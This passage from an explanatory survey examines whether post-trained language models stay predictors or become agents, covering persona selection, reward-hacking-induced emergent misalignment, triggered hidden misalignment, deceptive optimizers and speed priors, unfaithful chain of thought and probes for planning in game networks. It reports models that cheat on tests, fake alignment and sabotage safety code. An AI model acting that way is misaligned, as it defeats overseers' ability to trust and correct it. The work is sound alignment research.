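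In the router view, which lies between these two, post-training gives the network a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, and this mechanism can work towards a goal that no character has. For example, a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a lying Alice, but it could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In that case, the system as a whole deceives the user even though Bob is telling the truth.

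Under the operating-system view, unwanted agency arises by the character route, so a different prompt should remove it. Under the shoggoth view, it arises by the fine-tuning route if post-training created the network's aims. A router would also come from post-training, but it would be crude, and Marks and colleagues expect its "goal" to be fairly predictable from the training.

Some evidence for the persona selection model is that chatbots talk about themselves as if they were human, in ways no developer would have rewarded. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These claims are easier to explain if the model's Assistant is based largely on human characters than if it is an agent built from scratch.

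Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Tools that researchers train to find features in a base model usually also work on its post-trained version, and one study found that under 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model. However, the features that post-training creates may be harder to interpret, so researchers may undercount them.

A post-trained model also often behaves like a base model outside its usual chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued with the closing lines of a computer file, as if the request were text from that file. If the network had strong aims of its own, one might expect signs of them here too.

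### Preferences outside the Assistant's turn

One of their experiments counts against the view that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor. They wrote a message from a user, offering one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. One task was to calculate the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer. The other was to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply, which it strongly disfavours. The message stopped just before the result of the toss, and the model had to continue it.

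Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88 per cent of the time and with "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Marks and colleagues then paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five disfavoured ones, in both orders, to make 50 versions. The post-trained model again gave much higher probabilities to the results that led to preferred tasks, while its base model typically gave each result about 50 per cent. The post-trained model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's, and the result of a coin flip doesn't depend on which task an AI would like.

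The shoggoth view's explanation for this is that the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. Another is that the network has learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. A third, which is compatible with the operating-system view, is that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but all three are a problem for anyone who wants to use a post-trained model as a predictor. If a user asks for a careful human scientist's report, the Assistant's preferences may influence it, and a forecast may favour outcomes that the Assistant would like.

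### Objections to the persona selection model

One critic argued that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite of much of its evidence. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if models trained on insecure code had stayed well behaved, supporters could have said that those models had correctly inferred a careless programmer. The reply was that the code in those experiments looked deliberately harmful, and that the objection applies poorly to the model that began writing as if it were in the nineteenth century after learning archaic bird names. This is reasonable, but the critic's request for surprising predictions made in advance still stands.

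Another critic expects the distinction between the Assistant and the network to break down as developers use more RL. On this view, the Assistant's concepts would gradually change, rather than a hidden monster taking its place. Its concept of "honest", for instance, would come to permit any falsehood that helped finish a task. The result would have developed from a human-like character but would not resemble anybody in the pre-training data.

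Marks and colleagues accept that more post-training gives networks more opportunity to develop agency that doesn't come from a character. RL can produce such agency, because networks trained from scratch have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues have the impression that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offer no measurement.

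### Whether RL teaches anything new

If RL mainly brings out abilities the base model already has, the trained network is probably still close to a predictor, and better sampling from the base model might make RL unnecessary. If RL teaches new abilities, both conclusions are less certain.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RL on verifiable rewards, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For example, if a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, its pass@1 is 5 per cent, but its pass@256 is almost 100 per cent. If RL makes the model always solve one problem and never the other, both scores become 50 per cent. The model is then much more likely to be right on a single attempt, but it can solve fewer problems.

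Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved on another test. For 24 of those problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning.

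In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried to trace the improvement from RL to individual tokens. They ran a 4-billion-parameter base model alongside its RL-trained version on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. At each step, a program compared the two models' most probable next tokens. If they matched, the base model sampled the next token as usual, and if they differed, the program used the RL-trained model's token.

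The program borrowed about 4 per cent of the tokens, which raised the share of correct answers from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent for the RL-trained model. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model usually did, raised the share to 13.2 per cent. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, while the RL-trained model solved 61.4 per cent.

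These results fit the idea that RL mostly brings out existing abilities, since the base model wrote 96 per cent of the text. But a few tokens can have a large influence. The combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Similarly, someone who could change one word in every 25 of a letter could give it almost any meaning. If a few choices can redirect a chain of reasoning towards the right answer, a few might also redirect it towards an aim.

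Other evidence, however, suggests that training can give models new abilities. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) cites a conference paper whose title claims that language models learn new skills in RL by combining old ones. Marks and colleagues cite work by Donoway and colleagues in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training or multi-turn interaction with an environment might produce new reasoning.

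### When the reward favours cheating

The formula from Korbak and colleagues holds whether or not the reward measures what developers want. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that learning to reward hack can make a model misbehave much more widely.

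Researchers gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and attempt to sabotage the code of a safety research project, though the training had not rewarded these other behaviors. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

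This is a form of emergent misalignment in which the bad examples came from the model's own successful attempts rather than from a dataset researchers wrote. The experiment is the most direct evidence that RL can make a predictor less safe. However, the researchers had taught the model how to cheat, so we can't infer from the experiment how often this would happen in ordinary training.

It also doesn't settle whether RL creates an agent or selects a character. A predictor might infer a dishonest character from its own rewarded answers, as it might from insecure code. Results from inoculation prompting support this explanation. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned.

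A follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), studied the effect outside a company's own training tasks, with less clear results. A reader noticed that a prompt asking the model to cheat had led to the highest average rate of misalignment, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result on inoculation. Golechha and colleagues agreed with the reader that they could conclude little from this, because most of the rates were low and the error bars were wide.

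*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions against emergent misalignment can hide it, so that it appears only when the context contains a trigger. A developer might then test a model, find nothing wrong, and release it, and the model would act misaligned when a user's prompt contained the trigger.

### Prompts, labels and scores in place of RL

The simplest substitute for reinforcement learning is a better prompt. In 2021, Askell and colleagues turned a base model into a basic assistant by giving it a prompt containing fourteen conversations in which an assistant was helpful. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, but the examples take up space in the context window, and a prompt about an AI assistant makes the model predict what an AI would write.

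Hubinger and colleagues also mention soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of numbers that developers feed into the network in place of words. They use gradient descent to find numbers that produce the output they want. The network's weights don't change, so deleting the soft prompt restores the original predictor. But a soft prompt needn't correspond to any text a person could write, which makes it hard to tell what the model infers from it. If developers choose the numbers to maximise a reward, the result may favour a manipulative author, just as RL does.

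Developers can instead fine-tune the model on more examples of the text they want. Hubinger and colleagues think this is mostly safe because it resembles pre-training. They make an exception for training on the model's own highest-scoring outputs, which they consider essentially the same as RL. Avoiding RL therefore means avoiding any method that trains the model on its own outputs selected by score.

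In reward-conditioned training, developers label each text in a dataset with its score and train the model to predict the text from the label. Users then put the score they want in the prompt. In 2021, Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced Decision Transformer, a system that used this method to play video games and control simulated robots.

One advantage of reward conditioning over RL is that the user can choose to ask for a lower reward. In the example with three authors, RL always shifts probability towards the author with the highest reward. A user of a reward-conditioned model could instead ask for a score of exactly 1 and get the exceptional human's report, while asking for a score of 2 would get the manipulative AI's. In practice, an AI could also write a report that scored 1, and the user would have to know which scores were safe to ask for.

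### Sampling more carefully from the base model

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes a method that uses no training or reward. If RL mostly makes a model's likely answers more likely, a program could do the same by raising the probability of each complete text to a power, such as the fourth, and sampling texts in proportion to the result. Karan and Du call the resulting distribution the power distribution.

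The power distribution differs from low-temperature sampling, which raises the probability of each next token to a power regardless of what follows. For example, the word A might lead to a single continuation with a total probability of 0.4, while B leads to three continuations with 0.2 each. With a power of two, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so it usually starts with B. The power distribution gives A the same weight but B only 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it usually starts with A. It therefore favours early steps that lead to one very likely solution.

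Nobody can calculate the power distribution directly, because that would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text. The program approximates it by writing a block of text, rewriting everything after a random point, and comparing the two versions. It always keeps the new version if it fits the power distribution better, and sometimes keeps it otherwise. Karan and Du repeated this ten times for each block of 192 tokens, and generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

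The table compares their results with those of Zhang and colleagues, who tested the method on a newer model. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems that are generally easier than AIME's.

| Study | Test and base model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du | MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Karan and Du | MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
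| Zhang and colleagues | MATH500, Qwen3-4B | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

Karan and Du's method nearly matched RL in the first two rows, but low temperature alone raised the first model's score to 69.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used a fairly low temperature for their ordinary sampling, which may be one reason they found a smaller improvement. Karan and Du also beat RL on a programming test, but their RL models had trained only on mathematics. On AIME, power sampling left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition. It also needs more computation as answers get longer, because each rewrite covers more text. With blocks of the same size, a 30,000-token answer would require generating about 390 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later methods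 such as *Power-SMC* (2026) try to make power sampling faster.

Power sampling favours probable texts rather than highly rated ones, so its effect on safety depends on which author the prompt already makes most likely. If each of the three authors would write only one possible report, raising the probabilities to the fourth power would reduce the manipulative AI's share to less than one in 600 billion. But it would also reduce the exceptional human's share to about one in 7,000, so the user would nearly always get ordinary work. If the prompt is so ambitious that an AI author is already ten times as likely as a human, the same method raises those odds to 10,000 to one in the AI's favour.

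### What abstaining costs

RL is now a standard way to improve reasoning, and developers of the leading systems of 2026 rely on it heavily. Giving it up would substantially reduce performance. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, going without RL roughly halved the model's score on AIME, and power sampling recovered almost none of the loss. Those models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the loss could be quite different for a much larger system. It may be greatest for agents that work for hours, because pre-training data contains few complete records of people doing such tasks, including their mistakes and corrections.

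Where a program can check the answers, making many attempts could make up for some of the performance lost by leaving out RL. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that a base model with 256 attempts can match or beat an RL-trained one. But under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody can tell which one. For a technical report on an unsolved problem, a user would need a way to recognise the best attempt, and picking the highest-rated one brings back the selection that leaving out RL was meant to avoid.

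Some developers may accept these drawbacks. The Scientist AI proposal, for example, rules out rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers. However, a developer who publishes a base model's weights cannot stop others from applying RL to it, and a company that avoids RL may lose customers to competitors that use it.

Avoiding RL is most useful against agents that arise through fine-tuning, since RL is the part of post-training most likely to turn a model that predicts an agent into an agent itself. Avoiding RL has no effect on a learned optimizer that pre-training has already produced. The model can also still predict RL-trained characters, because chatbots have written a growing share of the text that base models learn from.

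Distillation, in which one model trains on another's answers, makes this problem worse. Yue and colleagues found that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns, so a developer who avoids RL could recover much of the lost ability by training on solutions from an RL-trained system. The model would then have learned to predict the work of an AI trained with a reward, even though the developer never used one.

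## Small, narrow and speed-limited models

Developers could also try to stop pre-training from producing a learned optimizer by making the network too small, too specialised or too fast to perform a search. People often conflate these limits, although a network's size and speed can vary independently.

### Four limits

| Limit | What developers restrict | What they hope to prevent |
|---|---|---|
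| Parameters | How many weights the network has | A model able to represent a very capable agent |
| Breadth of task | What the network learns to do | An all-purpose search, or an aim that concerns the wider world |
| Computation per output | How many steps the network runs before it produces a token | A long search inside the network |
| Preference for speed | Which program training favours among those that predict equally well | An optimizer winning out over a direct predictor |

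Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing the text once through a fixed stack of layers, called a forward pass. An ordinary transformer with fewer weights also does less computation per pass, so limiting either one usually limits the other. But a program can run the same small set of weights thousands of times, and some large models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token.

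A tight limit on parameters may even encourage search. A network with few weights has to compress what it learns, and a search procedure can be much shorter than the list of answers it replaces. A general procedure for solving mazes takes far less information to describe than every turn on the way through a huge maze. Training that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce the general procedure even if the data contained only one maze.

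### Short programs that run slowly

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger compared an optimizer with a lookup table that gives the same answers. The table is very large because it stores every answer, but it runs quickly. The optimizer has a short description because it needs only an objective and a way to search, but it has to generate and compare options every time. A direct predictor falls between them, because it applies rules to get from the input to the answer without comparing options.

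Penalising running time should favour direct prediction over search. A preference for programs that run quickly is called a speed prior, by analogy with the simplicity prior, which favours short programs. A deceptive optimizer should do especially badly under a speed prior because it has to both predict the text and work out whether predicting well still serves its aim.

How much this helps depends on the exact penalty. Suppose a direct predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe and runs for a million steps, while an equally accurate optimizer takes 900 bits and runs for a billion. A common penalty, which goes back to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the length in bits. The direct predictor's penalty is then about 1,000 + 20 = 1,020, and the optimizer's is about 900 + 30 = 930. The optimizer still has the lower penalty, and would until it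 ran about 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as the direct predictor.

The table gives the scores under several rules, and the lowest score wins under each rule. It also includes a lookup table that takes a billion bits and a thousand steps.

| Rule | Lookup table | Direct predictor | Optimizer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 900 | Optimizer |
| Length plus log₂ of steps | 1,000,000,010 | 1,020 | 930 | Optimizer |
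| Length plus one bit per million steps | 1,000,000,000 | 1,001 | 1,900 | Direct predictor |
| Steps | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | Lookup table |
| Length, with a cap of ten million steps | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | Excluded | Direct predictor |

The direct predictor wins only if somebody sets the penalty or the cap well. With a penalty of one bit per billion steps, the optimizer would win again, and a cap of 100,000 steps would exclude the direct predictor too. Hubinger objects in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), a forum post that sets out arguments on both sides, that the existence of a suitable speed prior helps little if nobody knows how to find it.

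### Whether the smallest circuit can contain an optimizer

Paul Christiano posed a simpler version of the problem in the 2018 forum post *Open question*, using boolean circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates without loops. Each gate operates once, so the number of gates measures both description length and total computation, and nobody has to decide how to weigh one against the other. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", his term for an optimizer that predicts well only while doing so serves some other aim.

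He suspected that it could not. If a daemon uses part of its circuit to decide whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could replace that part with a fixed "yes". The smaller circuit would predict just as well in training, and it would lack the part that could make it stop predicting well.

Turning this into a proof is hard, partly because nobody has a precise definition of a daemon. Its reasoning might also be so tangled with the rest of the circuit that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove. A proof would then have to show that a smaller circuit exists without showing how to build it. Christiano also thought the answer would have little direct practical relevance, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity. He hoped working on it would produce ideas for harder versions of the problem.

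His argument applies only to an optimizer that the task doesn't need. To predict an opponent's moves in a game, even the smallest circuit may have to contain a model of that opponent. An opponent who knew the circuit was learning from these games could play one way now and another later. Minimising the circuit therefore doesn't protect against the character route.

### Fast searches that find slow programs

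Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit that solves a task can behave deceptively even when the task doesn't call for it. A circuit might receive a set of labelled images and have to classify a new one, for any of a great many kinds of image. It could store a finished classifier for each kind, or contain a learning procedure that builds one from the examples.

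Suppose, with invented numbers, that each stored classifier takes 10,000 gates and the learning procedure takes ten million. Storing classifiers takes fewer gates when there are fewer than 1,000 kinds of image, and learning takes fewer when there are more. With enough kinds of image, the smallest circuit will therefore search for a model and then run it.

The fastest way to search for a model finds one that is easy to reach, which is not generally the fastest model. A model that is easy to reach probably has a short description, and short programs are the most likely to be optimizers. Developers who select for speed would get a circuit that searches quickly but selects its own models mostly for simplicity. If that search produced a deceptive model for even one task, the circuit would behave deceptively on that task, even though it was in a sense solving the problem as well as it could.

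The proof assumes that learning is the fastest way to solve some set of tasks and that this learning produces a deceptive model for at least one of them. A commenter pointed out that the proof doesn't depend on the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property. Hubinger agreed and said the discussion of search was there to make the assumptions plausible.

Another commenter doubted the assumption about learning. People train image classifiers because they don't know how to write one directly, the commenter argued, but the smallest circuit could contain the finished solution, however hard it was to find. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. He said there are too many such functions to store an answer for each, and it is hard to see what would beat a step-by-step search like gradient descent. The commenter agreed that a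 lookup table would fail but still expected a set of very good rules of thumb to be faster than learning. Neither side has a proof, and whether a speed prior could work on its own depends on which is right.

### Speed priors and actual training

Later posts added a more practical objection. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* describes the hope that a sharp speed prior would "squeeze out" the extra reasoning that deception requires, and responds with the argument about learning procedures. *Musings on the Speed Prior* adds that a network with memory can do the extra reasoning once and store the conclusion. After a deceptive network has stored "predict well for now", it spends extra computation only on looking that up.

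Ordinary training doesn't directly reward faster computation, because a transformer with 80 layers takes the same time to run whether it uses all of them or leaves half idle. Like the cap in the example, the architecture limits computation but doesn't penalize any amount below the limit. Deception may still make predictions worse indirectly, because layers that a network uses to plan for its own aim are not available for prediction.

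Developers could penalise slow computation, but this might make the model generalise worse. Hubinger gives the example of a program that learns to simulate balls bouncing around in a box. If each ball collides only with its neighbours during training, the fastest program checks only those pairs and fails once the balls start to mix. A simple program would check every pair, which is slower but still works. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, another post from 2022, describes the resulting dilemma, which is that simple functions tend to generalise well but simple programs may be more likely to be deceptive.

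Evidence from real networks is mixed. As developers enlarge a network, its performance on new data often improves, worsens around the size at which it can only just fit its training data, and then improves again. This pattern is called double descent. Hubinger points out that choosing the smallest network that fits the data means choosing one near the worst point. A commenter objected that these experiments mostly vary a network's width, meaning how much each layer does in parallel, and that extra width barely affects how long a parallel computer takes to run the network.

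Limiting the number of layers looks more promising. Hubinger said in the *AXRP* interview that search benefits from depth, because later layers can refine options that earlier layers produced. He also noted that networks perform about equally well across a wide range of width-to-depth ratios, so developers could make them shallower and wider without losing much performance. In 2022 he judged that favouring speed would probably make models safer, but that it might make them less competitive and was unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

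Hubinger and colleagues suggest a more limited use of speed penalties to guard against the simulation-hypothesis route. Developers could train a separate small model to turn facts about the world into the data a predictor would see, and strongly penalise it for running slowly. Considering every process that might have generated the data takes a lot of computation, so the penalty would make it hard for the small model to take simulations into account.

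### What fits into one pass

Developers who rely on a cap need to know how much a network can do below it. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and ordinary limits on numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class consists of the problems that circuits whose gates can take majority votes can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ excludes some fairly basic problems, such as deciding whether a route connects two points on an arbitrarily large map of one-way streets.

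The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out search on problems of ordinary size. Saparov and colleagues tested this in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) by training small transformers to find a path between two points in a graph. When they designed the training graphs so that shortcuts would not work, the networks learned to search. Each layer processed all the points in parallel, expanding the set of points identified as reachable from each one.

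With this method, if one layer finds everything within two steps, the next can combine those results to cover four, and ten layers could in principle cover about a thousand. A modest number of layers therefore doesn't guarantee that a network searches only a few steps ahead. But learning was a bigger obstacle than depth. The networks had more difficulty learning the task as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not help. The prompt supplied the destination, so these networks searched without any lasting goal of their own.

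Large language models can do a fair amount in one pass too. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tested models on maths problems that they had to answer immediately, without written working. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a typical AIME entrant three and a half minutes. The length of problem that the best models could solve half the time, measured in human minutes, had doubled roughly every nine months. The human times are rough because Opus 4.5 itself estimated them. Greenblatt also found that repeating the problem several times in the prompt improved recent models' scores, so a model can use extra computation even when it writes nothing down.

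Three and a half minutes of school mathematics is far from planning to deceive a developer. However, the trend means that the same restriction on written reasoning limits each new generation of models less.

### Letting written steps do the work

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could prevent the internal search over algorithms described earlier by keeping each pass too weak to perform it. The model would then solve difficult problems through many written steps, which break a hard prediction into easier ones and give the model more computation in total.

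The proposal depends on the order in which abilities develop. Overseers would use the model's written reasoning to help them inspect what happens inside a single pass. The reasoning as a whole must therefore become good enough to detect a search over algorithms before a single pass can run one. If a single pass can run such a search first, overseers will have no reliable way to detect it.

One objection is that the passes and the text together form a system that can search even if none of its parts can. A model might write down ten plans, score each of them and continue with the best. Each pass only predicts the next token, but the whole process compares options by a criterion. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in another paper that written steps almost entirely remove the theoretical limit. If the number of steps can grow as a power of the input's length, a transformer can solve any problem that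 an ordinary computer can solve in a similar number of steps.

This larger search has the advantage that people can read it, but only if the text reflects the computation, and often it doesn't. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25 per cent of the time. This is less worrying for problems that are too hard for a single pass, because the model then has to do some of its reasoning in the text. But it could still write that reasoning in a form that readers overlook.

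Written steps also bring back the risk that the model simulates an AI character, since they work partly by leading the model to predict a good reasoner, who may be an AI. Asking for a human reasoner makes this less likely but may leave some of the model's abilities unused, because people break problems into parts that suit people. Hubinger and colleagues consider telling the predicted human to divide the work in a way that suits an AI, but they point out that this would raise the probability the model assigns to the human's world containing AIs.

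Some newer designs undermine the safeguard by removing the fixed limit on computation. In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model can use its internal state as its next input without first turning it into a token. Hao and colleagues found that such a state could represent several possible next steps, which let the model explore them in parallel, much like a breadth-first search. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a recurrent-depth model, which runs the same block of layers as many times as the user chooses before producing a token. Their model had 3.5 billion parameters, but with enough repetitions it used as much computation as an ordinary model with about 50 billion.

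A recurrent-depth model has few weights and a long running time, the combination that favoured the optimizer in the worked example. Developers could restore the cap by fixing the number of repetitions, but they would give up the design's main advantage, and anyone else with the weights could raise the number again.

### Narrow services

Training a network on a narrow task might make it less likely to learn search. Suppose training can divide 1,000 units of effort between ready-made answers, which each help with only one of N tasks, and search, which helps with all of them but takes ten units of effort per unit of ability. Splitting all the effort evenly among ready-made answers gives each task 1,000/N units of ability, while putting it all into search gives each task 100. Ready-made answers are therefore better with two tasks, where they give each task 500 units, but search is better with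 a hundred tasks, where ready-made answers give each task only 10.

The model is crude, because some narrow tasks, such as chess, require search. Researchers have found signs of search inside small networks that only play games. Training on a narrow task might still prevent a network from developing aims beyond that task. For example, a network trained only on chess positions has no concept of its developers, so it cannot try to deceive them.

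Eric Drexler developed the idea of narrow systems furthest in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that highly advanced AI could take the form of many services, such as translating texts, designing parts or writing programs. Each would do a bounded task with bounded resources and then stop. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could improve rapidly and cover almost any task without containing a single agent that pursued long-term goals. A service could have broad knowledge even though its task was narrow. A translation service, for example, needs to know a lot about the world to translate well.

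Gwern Branwen had argued against designs of this kind in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that a system that can act is worth more to its owners than one that only advises, because they don't have to wait for a person to carry out the advice. It may also be more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect and how to use its computation. By this argument, competition would push people to connect the services and let the combined system run by itself. Harmless services connected in a loop can pursue a goal that no individual service has.

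Since 2019, AI companies have mostly moved away from narrow training. They now sell a single general model that translates, programs and plans, because broad training improves performance on each task. They can still offer it as a bounded service, but this restricts only what users ask for. A general model used only for translation still contains information about people, computers and AI developers, and it can still predict any character that a document suggests.

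### Small models can still play villains

Limiting the number of parameters does not prevent a model from simulating bad characters either. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes on narrow sets of harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Emergent misalignment appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of many chatbots. That model gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time, compared with up to 40 per cent for some of the larger models.

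The smallest model was also often incoherent, so it would simulate a malicious character poorly. But a character can affect what a model writes without having a detailed plan, and a model needs very little capacity to learn that someone who gives reckless advice on one subject will probably give it on others. Andreas's toy network, which was far smaller, learned to infer what kind of author was writing.

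Small size therefore limits the harm a malicious character can do more than it limits the chance of getting one. A half-billion-parameter model playing a malicious scientist could not hide a subtle flaw in a technical report, because it could not write a convincing report. Anything that makes a small model more capable, such as phi's textbook-like training data, also makes its malicious characters more capable.

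## Inspecting networks for internal search

Limits on size and speed make it harder for a network to search. To find out whether a trained network searches anyway, researchers look inside it. They have found planning in several networks, mostly ones that play games. Planning would be harder to interpret in a model of human text, because people plan and a good predictor has to represent their plans.

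### What would count as search

To establish that a network searches, an inspector should find options, a predicted outcome for each, and a criterion for choosing between them inside the network, and show that altering any of these can change its choice. For example, a navigation program might compare two roads to a station, estimate 20 minutes for one and 30 for the other, and recommend the quicker. Closing the quicker road, raising its estimate to 40 minutes, or asking for the shortest distance instead could each change the recommendation.

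Many studies test only whether a network represents a plan, which is a weaker property than search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as just a sequence of future actions. A network "causally represents" a plan if a simple model can read the plan from the network's internal state, and changing that state changes the plan to match. A network could meet this definition with a memorised plan. Under the paper's definition, search also requires generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best.

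Researchers mainly use three tools. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information, such as a future move, from a network's activations. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another to measure how much they affect the output. The third tool is strengthening or suppressing individual sparse features, which are components of activations that researchers have also used to find personas.

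A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. The network might not use it, or the probe might have computed the answer itself. Careful researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network or on the raw input, and then intervene on the activations to see whether the network's behaviour changes.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without that program. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that picks a move in one forward pass and reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Its developers trained it to match the results of searches by an earlier model. It is therefore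 a predictor of sorts, but the moves it predicts come from a search for winning moves.

Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate. The network treats each square much as a language model treats a token, so the researchers could examine the activations for the square where the rook would land.

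The researchers made small changes to each position, such as adding a piece, that affected this network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square of the player's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the next most influential square lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

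The researchers also found an attention head (a component that passes information between squares) that often carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's. Setting this one connection to zero changed only one of about 1.5 million numbers, but lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe identified the later move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a randomly initialised network.

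This is good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play and did not claim that the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers alternative sequences and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position. It remains unclear what criterion the network might use to choose between sequences.

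A network's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the middle layers favour the right move but the final output does not. It attributes these failures to learned priors that override the look-ahead. An inspector who predicted the network's behaviour from a search found inside it would therefore sometimes be wrong.

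### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a type of recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns to solve Sokoban levels by reinforcement learning, without being given an explicit model of the game.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read the direction in which a box would next leave each square. Drawn as arrows, these directions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait before moving.

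To test whether these plans mattered, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels. Each level in the first set had a short and a long route for the player, and each level in the second had a short and a long route for a box. They changed the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as chosen. The network then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases in the player levels, depending on the layer, and in 56 to 81 per cent in the box levels. Random changes of similar size led to the long route in at most 34 per cent of cases on average.

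Taufeeque and colleagues could read box movements from a similar network about 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. But they found no representation of how good each plan was, and in 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing plans.

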